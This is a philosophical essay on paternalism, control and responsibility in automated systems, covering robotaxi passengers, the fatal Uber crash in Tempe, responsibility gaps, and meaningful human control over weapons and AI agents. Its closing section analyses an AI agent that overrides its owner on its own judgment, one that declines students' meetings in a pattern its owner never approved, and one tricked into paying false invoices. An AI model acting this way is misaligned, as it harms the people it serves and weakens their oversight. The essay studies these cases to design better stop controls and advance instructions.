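A car that refuses to stop in front of a lorry protects both the lorry driver and its own passenger. We can test which of them justifies the refusal by removing the lorry from the example. If the car still refused to let an adult out on an empty road at three in the morning because she might come to harm, it would be overruling her for her own good.

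Philosophers call this *paternalism*. On Gerald Dworkin's widely used definition, acting paternalistically means interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, to make her better off. All three conditions must hold, so a car is not being paternalistic if it refuses to stop in a traffic lane to protect the lorry driver, or if it warns the passenger but leaves her free to get out.

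Overruling the passenger to protect others is easier to defend than overruling her for her own good. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that preventing harm to others can justify overruling a person, but that the person's own good is not a sufficient reason. The drivers behind have not agreed to any risk and may have no time to avoid the car. But the company has to tolerate some risk, because every stop creates some for somebody and passengers have to be able to get out.

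Mill accepted one kind of interference that looks paternalistic. If a man is about to cross a bridge that an official knows to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, the official may pull him back, because the man does not want to fall into the river. A car told to stop on a level crossing does much the same for its passenger if it clears the crossing first. When harm is possible but not certain, Mill thought the official should warn the man and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated to think properly.

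Joel Feinberg developed these exceptions in *Harm to Self* (1986). *Soft paternalism* allows people to stop someone from harming herself only if her choice is not voluntary enough, or while they find out whether it is. *Hard paternalism* allows it even if she has chosen freely and knows the risk. Feinberg defended only the soft kind. He also thought that the more serious and irreversible the harm, the more voluntary the choice has to be.

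### Four passengers on the same dark road

Suppose a car can stop safely in a lay-by on an unlit country road. It is a freezing night, the nearest village is four kilometres away, and nobody else is at risk. The passenger asks to get out.

| Passenger | Is the order a considered choice? | What the car should do |
|---|---|---|
| Nine-year-old travelling alone | Hardly | Drive on and call a parent |
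| Drunk adult | Depends how drunk | Stop, offer to take him home, and call staff if he seems not to know where he is |
| Panicking adult | Not at the moment | Stop, open the doors and wait |
| Calm adult | Yes | Warn her and let her out |

The child is the easiest case. Nyholm notes that control over one's own child can even be good, and few people would object if the car kept her inside. But the car's authority to do so comes from her parents, so it should put her in touch with them instead of relying on its makers' opinion of what is good for children.

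Drink affects judgement by degrees. A man who has had three glasses of wine and wants to walk the last four kilometres is probably making an ordinary mistake, but one too drunk to know where he is could die of cold if he gets out. Many people take a taxi because they have been drinking, so a company that overruled every drunk passenger would be overruling a good share of its customers on a Saturday night.

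A passenger could also settle the matter while sober. Dworkin discusses Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his orders when he heard the Sirens. A passenger who sets the app at six o'clock to take him home whatever he says at midnight has given a similar order. If the car then drives on, it carries out his own plan. The order would need exceptions, since he might be ill at midnight as well as drunk.

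Shutting the panicking passenger in the car is a poor way to calm her, particularly if the car is what frightens her. This weakens the case for keeping her there under Mill's exception for people too agitated to think, although she fits it. Panic usually passes, so if the car stops, opens its doors and waits, she can decide a few minutes later whether to get back into the warm car.

A calm adult may want to get out to look at the stars or walk off an argument. The car's makers may think this unwise, and they may be right, but only hard paternalism would justify keeping her inside. A message that it is five below zero and four kilometres to the village gives her the warning that, in Mill's example, an official owes a man about to cross an unsafe bridge.

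Most of the danger on this road comes after the car drives away. A company could reduce it by having the car wait for ten minutes with its lights on after anyone gets out in such a place. This would protect passengers who are drunk or panicking, as well as calm adults, without overruling any of them. The company would lose ten minutes' fares.

### Wrong guesses, and right ones that nobody asked for

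The table treats the type of passenger as known, but an aligned system has to guess it from signs such as a raised voice or slurred speech, which can also come from a stroke or a disability. Suppose that 50 out of every 1,000 adults who ask to get out in such places are not capable of making that decision. A system that recognises 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would flag 45 people who need protection and 95 who don't. If the flag locks the doors, the company holds about two capable adults for every person it protects. If the flag only connects the passenger to a support agent, each of the 95 is delayed by perhaps a minute.

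Better guessing would reduce these errors, but it would not answer every objection to deciding for somebody else. Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023), in *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, warn that technology can bypass people's own decisions and leave personal matters to designers, manufacturers or policy-makers, who have neither the right nor any particular competence to decide them. Delegated control, as Yampolskiy imagines it, answers the objection about competence but not the one about the right to decide. If the car takes its passenger to the gym and she enjoys the workout, she has still had no say in how she spent her evening.

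For some choices, there may be no right guess. Kozlovski considers decisions in which the reasons make neither option better, but don't make the two equally good. The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of a person choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. A passenger deciding whether to get out early to see an old friend or go home to her family may face a smaller version of this choice. Ruth Chang, another philosopher, argues that a person can give herself a new reason to choose an option by committing to it. If Chang is right, even a system that knew the passenger perfectly could not work out the best answer in advance, because the answer would depend on a commitment she had not yet made.

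Kozlovski suspects that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale of reasons cannot handle such choices, because it seems to require a numerical value for each reason. This objection is not quite fair, since the scale only ranks reasons. But ranking them doesn't help either when the plans involving the friend and the family are equally distant.

A passenger can hand over many decisions and still gain autonomy. Santoni de Sio and Fossa distinguish three forms of it: deciding how the car drives, being free to travel in pursuit of a good life, and having a say in transport policy. They argue that cars in which people keep some of the driving are better for the first form, while important benefits of the second require full automation. If getting about matters more to a passenger than handling the car, she loses much less autonomy when the car overrules her about exactly where to stop than when it overrules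 her about whether to end the trip. The third form matters in the tunnel because passengers there have no time to argue about what counts as an emergency, but they could have helped to write the rule beforehand.

### When control is good to have, and over whom

A passenger who has enjoyed her workout can complain about losing her say only if having a say is worth something in itself. Nyholm thinks control is sometimes valuable in this way. Writers on AI mostly value control as a means to safety, but people also value self-control for its own sake. Nyholm cites the Stoics, who saw self-control as part of virtue, and Immanuel Kant, who thought it could seem part of a person's inner worth, although he held that it was good without qualification only when joined to a good will. Self-control is also an aspect of personal autonomy. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum counts control over one's environment,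 which for her includes taking part in politics and owning property, among the capabilities that make up a dignified life.

Nyholm thinks controlling another adult is usually bad in itself, with slavery as the extreme case. He therefore recommends always asking who is controlling whom or what. He also recommends moderation, because even people who are right to want some control can want too much and become "control freaks".

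These views lead Nyholm to what he calls the *new control problem*, the question of when complete control over robots and AI is unambiguously good. If a robot looks and behaves like a human being, wanting complete control over it may symbolise wanting to control a person, even if the robot has no mind. Yet giving up control may be dangerous. He advises against building humanlike robots without a strong reason, such as their use in therapy for autistic children.

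A driverless car barely raises this problem. A passenger who presses a stop button is not acting out the domination of a human being, even though Elon Musk has described Tesla's cars as "semi-conscious robots on wheels". The problem would be more serious if the car chatted in a human voice and begged her not to press the button, which is a good reason not to build such a car.

Nyholm has a more positive proposal for machines that are not humanlike. If an AI system pursues its user's goals, it may count as an extension of her agency, and her control over it as a form of self-control. Losing control of it would then be a failure of self-control, a little like drinking too much and then losing control of a car.

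A robotaxi fits this proposal awkwardly because it serves two agents: the passenger, who wants to get somewhere, for the length of a trip, and the company all day. Nyholm allows that organisations can have extended self-control too, so a company may deserve credit for controlling its fleet. But if the company uses the car to keep an adult inside for her own good, it is also controlling another person, and Nyholm's praise for self-control does not cover that.

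In a reply published in 2023, the philosopher Vacek argues that nobody should want complete control. Complete control over a car would mean choosing every touch of the brakes, which would defeat the purpose of a car that drives itself. It is more sensible to want *considerable control*, meaning control that is extensive and robust enough for the situation. This suits a passenger, who needs to be able to end the trip but has little use for a say in braking force. The term is too vague, though, to determine whether a stop within two minutes is soon enough.

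Vacek also denies that controlling another adult is always wrong. Employers and heads of research projects do it properly every day, within the limits of their roles. A teacher may stop a pupil from smoking in the classroom but may not make the pupil befriend a classmate. Vacek thinks similar limits help explain why people should not be able to make a car stop abruptly in the middle of the road.

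The company's role also limits what it may require of passengers. That role is to take people safely where they want to go, so the company may insist on seat belts and refuse to stop in a live lane. Whether a passenger exercises, or walks the last four kilometres in the cold, is outside that role. Once the car has stopped in a safe place, a sober adult who wants to get out should not have to explain why.

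## Who is responsible when the person in the car has little control

A passenger who is entitled to stop the car may also be held responsible for stopping it or for letting it drive on. Philosophers usually hold someone responsible for a harm only if that person had power over the outcome, knew or should have known the relevant facts, and had a fair chance to act.

Suppose a robotaxi travelling at 50 km/h has not detected a man lying in the road 60 metres ahead. The passenger looks up from her phone, takes two seconds to understand what she is seeing, and needs another second and a half to find and press the stop button. The car is now 11 metres from the man. Even a hard stop would take 12 metres, and the button only makes the car begin a search for a place to pull over. She knew about the danger but had almost no power to prevent the harm, so it would be unfair to blame her.

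Suppose the car has turned onto a closed road where people are working, and its passenger watches it weave between them at walking pace for two minutes without saying anything. If it hits one of them, she deserves some of the blame, as she would if she were in a taxi and said nothing while the driver kept nodding off. Her share is small because watching the road was not her job.

A passenger who says "stop" and causes a crash may have a good defence. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, distinguish justifications, excuses and exemptions. Smoke in the cabin could justify a risky stop. A passenger who mistook a bonfire for a fire in the car has an excuse, and a four-year-old is exempt because he is too young to blame. An adult who pulls the emergency lever as a joke, having seen a lorry behind the car, has none of these defences.

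### The argument for a responsibility gap

If the passenger is not responsible, it seems that somebody else must be. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that this may be false. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, summarise his reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it.
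2. Nobody can adequately predict or control a machine that keeps learning from its surroundings.
3. So nobody is responsible for what such a machine does.

Society must then either give up these machines or accept harms for which nobody is responsible. Matthias thought people could not do without the machines.

Robert Sparrow drew the opposite conclusion about autonomous weapons in 2007:

1. A just war requires that somebody can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
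2. If a weapon chooses its own targets and kills civilians, its programmers could not foresee the choice, its commander did not make it, and nobody can meaningfully punish the machine.
3. So it is wrong to use such weapons.

Matthias's first premise is too strong if it requires people to predict each thing a machine does. Suppose a company expects one dangerous stop in every 100,000, and its cars make a million stops a year. It can't tell which stops will be dangerous, but the chance that none will be in a given year is about 1 in 22,000. A company that knows this and sends the cars out anyway can hardly claim that it didn't foresee the danger.

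Johannes Himmelreich, another philosopher, argued in 2019 that commanders can control whether an autonomous weapon does harm without choosing its targets. They have this control if, across a wide enough range of circumstances, the harm depends on their decision to deploy the weapon. Similarly, a robotaxi company can prevent its cars from hitting anyone by keeping them in the depot. This argument works better for a fleet than for a single trip, because sending out one car on one trip hardly ever leads to a crash, while sending out a thousand cars for a year may well lead to several.

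Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that some gaps exist but deny that they are always a problem. Society tolerates it when a bridge occasionally collapses even though everyone took reasonable care. Simpson and Müller think society can tolerate AI failures too, if the makers reduce the risk as far as is technically feasible and protect each individual, as well as lowering the total number of deaths. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes an answer to the main question, because engineers have established standards of care for bridges but not for AI. Their reply is weaker for cars now that the new UN rules set the performance of a competent human driver as the minimum, though regulators still have to decide what that means for a stop in a tunnel.

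### Four gaps with different causes

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think this debate focuses too much on blame. They distinguish four kinds of responsibility that people can lose when they use AI.

| Gap | What is missing | Example after a bad stop |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who can fairly take the blame | Everyone involved has a good excuse |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to one another | A support agent cannot tell the passenger why the car passed three lay-bys |
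| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to citizens | The city that licensed the cars cannot find out, because the software is a trade secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know they have a duty to prevent harm, and are able and willing to do so | The engineers made stops more comfortable, but nobody considered the traffic behind |

Machine learning is only one cause of these gaps. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a car whose behaviour depends on its driver, the manufacturer, two software companies, data from other drivers, and the agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. Each may contribute a little to a crash that no one involved could have foreseen. This "problem of many hands" existed in large bureaucracies long before driverless cars.

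Closing one gap may leave the others open. If the car recorded a clear reason for every stop, support staff could explain the stops to passengers, but the records would prevent few crashes unless an engineer felt responsible for reading them. Compensation would help an injured passenger, but she would not learn from it what went wrong. The gap in active responsibility is probably the most useful one to close, because it exists before anybody gets hurt.

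### Tracing a stop back to a person

The *tracing condition* concerns the people who could prevent harm as well as answer for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed it from cases like that of a drunk driver, who cannot control his car properly by the time he crashes. He is still responsible, because he chose to drink when he knew that he would be driving. They extend this idea to systems that involve several people and machines. At least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system must

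- understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and the possible effects of using it; and
- understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects because of their role.

The same person must meet both requirements. In a robotaxi, the obvious candidates are the passenger, the remote assistant and the engineer.

The passenger usually understands the car less than anyone else involved. She may know where the stop button is, but not how the car chooses a stopping place or whether it can detect a motorcycle behind it, and in an emergency she has only seconds to find out. She probably also thinks of herself as a customer and would be surprised if anyone expected her to take responsibility for the car's driving.

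A remote assistant has training and can see through the car's cameras. But he may join mid-trip without knowing what happened a minute earlier, and he may have a queue of other requests, as Waymo's staff did during the San Francisco power cut. Because he only advises the driving system, he may also assume that it will reject bad advice.

The engineer has months to study the software and can test it, but she may still not understand how the whole car behaves if she wrote only the part that detects kerbs. She is also far from the crash in time and place, which makes it easy to believe that the operations team is responsible for what happens on the road.

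Together, these people may have the understanding and awareness that the condition requires, even though no one of them has both. Suppose the engineer knows the car cannot detect a person trapped underneath it, but thinks remote staff are responsible for checking. The remote assistant accepts this responsibility but believes the car would detect the person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same problem in the military, where programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon. They conclude that there is arguably a responsibility gap.

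They also think users should check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. For example, an airline pilot should find out before take-off whether he will be able to override the collision-avoidance system. Designers must make such checks possible. A robotaxi company could let passengers try the stop button while the car is parked, which would at least show them where it is and whom it calls.

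The phrase "in a position to understand" makes the condition easy to meet on paper. A company could do so by appointing a safety director, giving her access to every document and telling her that she is accountable, even if she has no time to read them. But tracing also requires people who are able and motivated to prevent harm. Whether a company has such people depends on its staffing, training and habits, which an organisation chart does not show.

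### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars, a Volvo with an experimental driving system, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat, with instructions to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The most detailed account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

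| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The system reclassifies her as an unknown object and predicts that she will stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It reclassifies her as an unknown object, partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her |
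| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency and holds off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez starts to steer |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later. The system had tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds without classifying her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

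Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After that second, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to make it less severe. The system gave Vasquez no alert when the delay began, although Uber was relying on her to act during it.

Volvo's emergency braking might have saved Herzberg, but Uber's system switched it off. The companies thought the two systems' radars would interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the results are probably somewhat optimistic.

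Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving. Her last long look began about six seconds before the impact and lasted about five. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. It named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash.

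The investigators also criticised Uber, which had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one about five months earlier. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. On the same stretch of road earlier that evening, Vasquez had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly while impaired by drugs.

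Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. In a March 2019 letter, the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable as a corporation. That office had taken the case because the local prosecutors had previously worked with the company. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide but pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*.

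Her lawyers disputed part of the official account. They said she had been looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee, while the television show played on a personal phone on the passenger seat. But soon after the crash, she had told investigators that the work phone was on the passenger seat and that she had been using the car's tablet, which recorded no such use. Her lawyers also argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee.

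### Being assigned to intervene and being able to

Vasquez had *formal control* of the car because Uber had assigned her to intervene and given her working brakes and a steering wheel. *Effective control* also requires a realistic chance of noticing a problem and dealing with it in time. Vasquez would probably have had that chance if she had been watching the road, but she looked up too late to have it.

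The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

The term fits Vasquez only in part. She broke Uber's rule against using a phone, and an attentive person in her seat could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But research cited by the NTSB confirms that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and Vasquez had completed the same test route 73 times in autonomous mode. A company that gives someone this job should expect their attention to drift, and Uber had cameras to guard against this and, until shortly before the crash, a second operator. It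 is fair to blame Vasquez for looking away and Uber for relying so heavily on her attention.

After the crash, Uber returned to two operators per car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed cameras that raised an alert when the driver looked away for several seconds. These changes made it more likely that an operator would intervene in time, but gave operators no new ways to control the car.

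Even a person who is paying attention may need longer to take over than designers assume. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, cite an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers took between two and 26 seconds to resume control. At 120 km/h, a car covers 67 metres in two seconds and almost 870 in 26. The drivers were not in an emergency and could take their time, so the longest delays are weak evidence of how fast people react to danger. Still, a design that gives every driver five seconds would give some of them too little time. Calvert and colleagues point out that people can be formally responsible for interventions that nobody could reasonably expect of them.

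Robotaxi passengers normally lack even formal control, since nobody assigns them to supervise the driving. A company could change this by requiring passengers in its terms to press "stop" whenever they see a danger. That would create a moral crumple zone by making untrained customers with a poor view of the road responsible for catching the system's mistakes.

### Looking for control gaps instead of culprits

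Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2023 that the search for somebody to blame distracts people from the real problem. They restate the argument in *Artificial agents*. On their definition, a responsibility gap exists if a machine does something for which blame is fitting but no human can be blamed for it. They think this is incoherent:

1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame somebody.
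2. There can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it.
3. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to blame somebody.
4. So a responsibility gap, as defined, cannot exist.

They offer two explanations for cases that look like gaps. The harm may have been an accident for which nobody deserves blame, or somebody may deserve blame indirectly, such as an engineer who neglected a safety check months earlier. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks add that people overestimate how much blame is fitting because they imagine an adult doing what the machine did. They think a young child would be a better comparison, because children, like the machine, lack the moral understanding needed for blame.

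As an alternative, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose the *control gap*. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio applied this term to the inattentive Tesla driver, but here it describes a machine that has less control over its behaviour than it should have, or should imitate if it cannot understand moral reasons. In practice, such a machine exposes people to more risk than is morally acceptable. Designers, manufacturers and regulators have a duty to close these gaps, for example through meaningful human control, safety engineering or better regulation.

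Uber's car had a control gap whenever it drove where people might cross away from a crosswalk. The company's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before one killed Herzberg. An engineer looking for control gaps could have found this one during those drives, when an investigator would have had no culprit to look for. This is a good reason to adopt the proposal, which Baum and colleagues adopt for AI agents.

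The argument that responsibility gaps are impossible is less convincing, because it depends on how a gap is defined. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a culpability gap as the risk that nobody can legitimately be blamed for a harm. They do not say that blame would be fitting anyway, so their definition contains no contradiction. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks accept that other definitions can be useful. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) also calls the current concept defective, but proposes splitting it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

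Control gaps can also bring back the old problem of having no obvious person to blame. Suppose ten suppliers each build one part of a car's stopping system, and each part has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in an emergency. Each supplier has met a reasonable standard, but the whole system fails almost once in a hundred emergencies, which may be far too often. If nobody had the job of checking the total, there is a control gap but no obvious person to blame for it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could reply that the company that assembled the car should have given somebody that job. This is usually right, but it is harder to apply when the parts belong to separate organisations, such as a carmaker, a phone network and a city's traffic department.

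Even if every control gap were closed, some people would still be harmed, because an acceptable risk is rarely zero. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* considers how people harmed in such cases can make sense of what happened to them. A bereaved family may accept that nobody was at fault and still want an explanation, an apology and money to live on.

### Who pays when nobody in the vehicle drives

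Victims or their families can receive compensation even if nobody is found to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that some forms of civil liability require only a fairly simple causal connection to the harm, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death, although prosecutors never charged the company.

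In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay when an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, if the government has recognised the vehicle as able to do so. The victim doesn't have to prove a software defect. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will also protect a person in the driving seat from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, once that part is in force.

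German law makes the vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, liable for injuries it causes even if the keeper did nothing wrong. The law doubles the usual limit on compensation for deaths and injuries to €10 million when an automated driving function caused the harm. The injured person can also sue the manufacturer. New EU rules on product liability apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They treat software as a product and let a court presume a defect if the technology makes the defect excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

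In the United States, liability depends mostly on state law, and an injured person usually has to show that a company was negligent or its product defective. Proving this can require expensive experts and access to the company's data. Criminal cases against companies are rarer. Cruise agreed in 2024 to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for giving federal regulators a false report about its San Francisco crash, not for dragging the woman along the road.

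Rules that make a company or its insurer pay give them a financial reason to prevent crashes, but only if the payments are large enough to matter. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "legal solutionism", the belief that new liability rules are enough. An insurer can pay a claim without anyone at the robotaxi company learning why the car stopped where it did.

None of these systems treats a robotaxi passenger as the driver just because she is on board. She could still be liable for negligence if she grabbed the steering wheel or pulled an emergency lever for fun. A court would normally ask what a reasonable person would have done with the information she had, so a passenger who pulled the lever because she honestly and reasonably thought the car was on fire should not have to pay for the crash that followed.

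## What the case shows about weapons and AI agents

Someone who launches an autonomous weapon or gives a task to an AI agent may have a way to tell it to stop, but is less likely than a robotaxi passenger to know when to use it. The passenger can look out of the window, while the person who launches a weapon may see nothing of what it is about to hit. People often give a task to an AI agent so that they can attend to something else.

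### Where "meaningful human control" comes from

The phrase comes from Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons and is named after a treaty clause on reviewing new ones. The British government had promised parliament that weapons would always operate under human control. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) pointed out that this promise was hard to reconcile with the Ministry of Defence's doctrine. The ministry had described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The ministry wrote that letting the aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and would be legal if the system applied the laws of war properly.

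Article 36 therefore asked for *meaningful* human control over *individual attacks*, with three requirements. The operator and planners need adequate information about the target area, why the system proposes a particular target, and the weapon's likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

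The other two requirements achieve little without the information. Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) gives the example of a person who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on and knows nothing else. Although this person takes a positive action and a court could hold them to account, a wire from the light to the gun would have the same effect.

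The words "individual attacks" matter too, because Article 36 did not think it was enough that somebody always sets some limits on a weapon's mission. Some ships already carry anti-missile systems that fire automatically. Defenders of these systems argue that the operator understands the sensors and decides where and for how long the systems run. Article 36 objected that British doctrine gave no guidance on how tight such limits must be. It accepted that one attack may target several objects, but held that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that each need timely human consideration.

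As the phrase spread, people often left out "over individual attacks". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, asks whether the control is then over weapon systems, their critical functions or each attack. A navy that can switch off a gun controls the system, even if nobody on board considered what it was firing at. *Key elements of meaningful human control* (Moyes 2016), a later Article 36 paper, also observes that different groups use the phrase differently. The tracking and tracing conditions are philosophers' attempts to say what meaningful human control requires.

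### The weapons talks at the end of 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. By November 2026 an expert group had agreed on "elements for an instrument", but not on whether the instrument should be legally binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of the year. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol.

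The review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November with a weaker mandate. The expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross called this a missed opportunity and pointed to a resolution that a UN General Assembly committee approved in October, in which 163 states called for negotiations.

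Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons yet, although the general laws of war apply to them.

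### What "stop" means for a weapon

The laws of war already contain a kind of stop command. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. This duty is useful only if somebody can see the mistake and still halt the weapon.

A commander who tells an armed drone to stop could mean three things. *Aborting* breaks off the current attack, but the drone stays in the air and may choose another target a minute later. *Recalling* brings it back, with a live warhead, to the people who launched it. *Disabling* keeps it from attacking again, but a disabled drone falls and may land on somebody. None of these is as safe as stopping a car on the hard shoulder. Some weapons, including ordinary shells and many rockets, cannot receive commands after launch.

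Even if a drone accepts orders, its operator may have too little time to stop it. Suppose it flies at 50 metres per second and selects a vehicle 400 metres away. It will reach the vehicle in eight seconds. An operator watching the video needs five seconds to recognise that the vehicle is an ambulance and two more to send the order. The drone is then 50 metres from the ambulance and has one second to turn away. If the operator is watching four drones, he may well be looking at another screen. He may not even know what to look for. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a person who activates such a weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where.

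The order also has to reach the weapon. Armed forces want autonomous weapons partly because enemies jam radio links, and the same jamming blocks a stop command. A designer can make the weapon stop attacking when it loses contact, but then the enemy can end any attack with a jammer. If the weapon carries on, the operator loses control just when the situation may be changing. Stopping can also be deadly, since switching off a ship's defensive gun while a missile approaches could kill the crew.

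Limits on time and place work like a stop command given in advance. If civilian vehicles enter a target area at random, on average once every five hours, the chance that at least one enters during a mission of *t* hours is 1 − exp(−*t*/5). That is about 3% for a ten-minute mission and 86% for a ten-hour one. A short mission therefore prevents many of the mistakes that a stop command would come too late to correct, but planners can set a sensible limit only if they know who uses the area.

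### A stop button for software

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires a more literal stop command. The people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

This applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those screening job applicants or assessing people's credit. The Act excludes purely military systems and leaves cars mainly to the EU's vehicle-approval rules, so the requirement doesn't cover armed drones or robotaxis. The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products. Baum and colleagues explain that the company providing a system must make oversight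 possible, and the organisation using it must assign a competent person to oversee it.

An AI agent often has no clear safe state. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 files to a new folder, and its owner says "stop" after 6,000. Yampolskiy's four types of control would give different results.

| Type of control | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Halts at once, perhaps with one file half copied |
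| Implicit | Finishes the current file, then halts |
| Aligned | Infers that the files were going to the wrong folder, and puts them back |
| Delegated | Needs no order, and halts if it decides that she is better off with the old folder |

Even the implicit stop leaves her files in two places, which could break any program that needs them together. If the agent had copied all the files before deleting any, she could have stopped it during the copying without losing a file or breaking such a program.

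Payments are harder because the agent may have to keep going to reach a safe state. Suppose an agent sells its owner's shares to pay a tax bill due at midnight. If it halts after the sale, she has lost the shares and still owes the tax, so the agent should probably finish, like a car already on a level crossing. But if a fraudster has tricked the agent into paying false invoices, it should halt at once, because every further payment is a loss. An agent therefore needs both an ordinary stop and an emergency stop, much as the Cybercab has a button and a door lever.

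The emergency stop must also halt everything the agent has started, including any transfer it has scheduled for the morning and any work it has passed to other agents. Otherwise, these could continue after the agent itself has stopped. Designers can make stopping safer by holding each payment for an hour before releasing it. If the agent makes 30 payments an hour, its owner could then cancel the last 30.

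### Setting an agent's terms in advance

A stop button is not much help against harm that builds up from small, reasonable steps. In Baum and colleagues' example, the research-group leader's agent answers her mail and arranges her meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. Over a week it declines many meetings, each for a plausible reason, such as a full diary. Students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the refusals go to students who need supervision. She would never have agreed to this pattern, but no single refusal would have made her press "stop".

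The agent would save her little time if she approved every action, but if she looked only at overall results, she wouldn't notice the problem until the students had gone without help. Baum and colleagues propose that she exercise much of her control before the agent starts, by writing a *normative agenda*. Its four parts are shown here with examples of what she might write.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
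| Purposes | Answer routine mail within a day |
| Limits | Never send unpublished work outside the group |
| Considerations | Supervising students matters more than talking to journalists |
| Escalation conditions | Ask me before declining the same student twice |

The agenda gives the agent her distal reasons, the broader plans and values behind each message. She has to write these down for an agent, though a human secretary would learn many of them by working in the department and asking questions. Baum and colleagues don't expect her to get this right the first time. She inspects what the agent has done, finds commitments she had never put into words, and revises the agenda. She can still intervene while the agent works, and the escalation conditions specify when it must ask her to.

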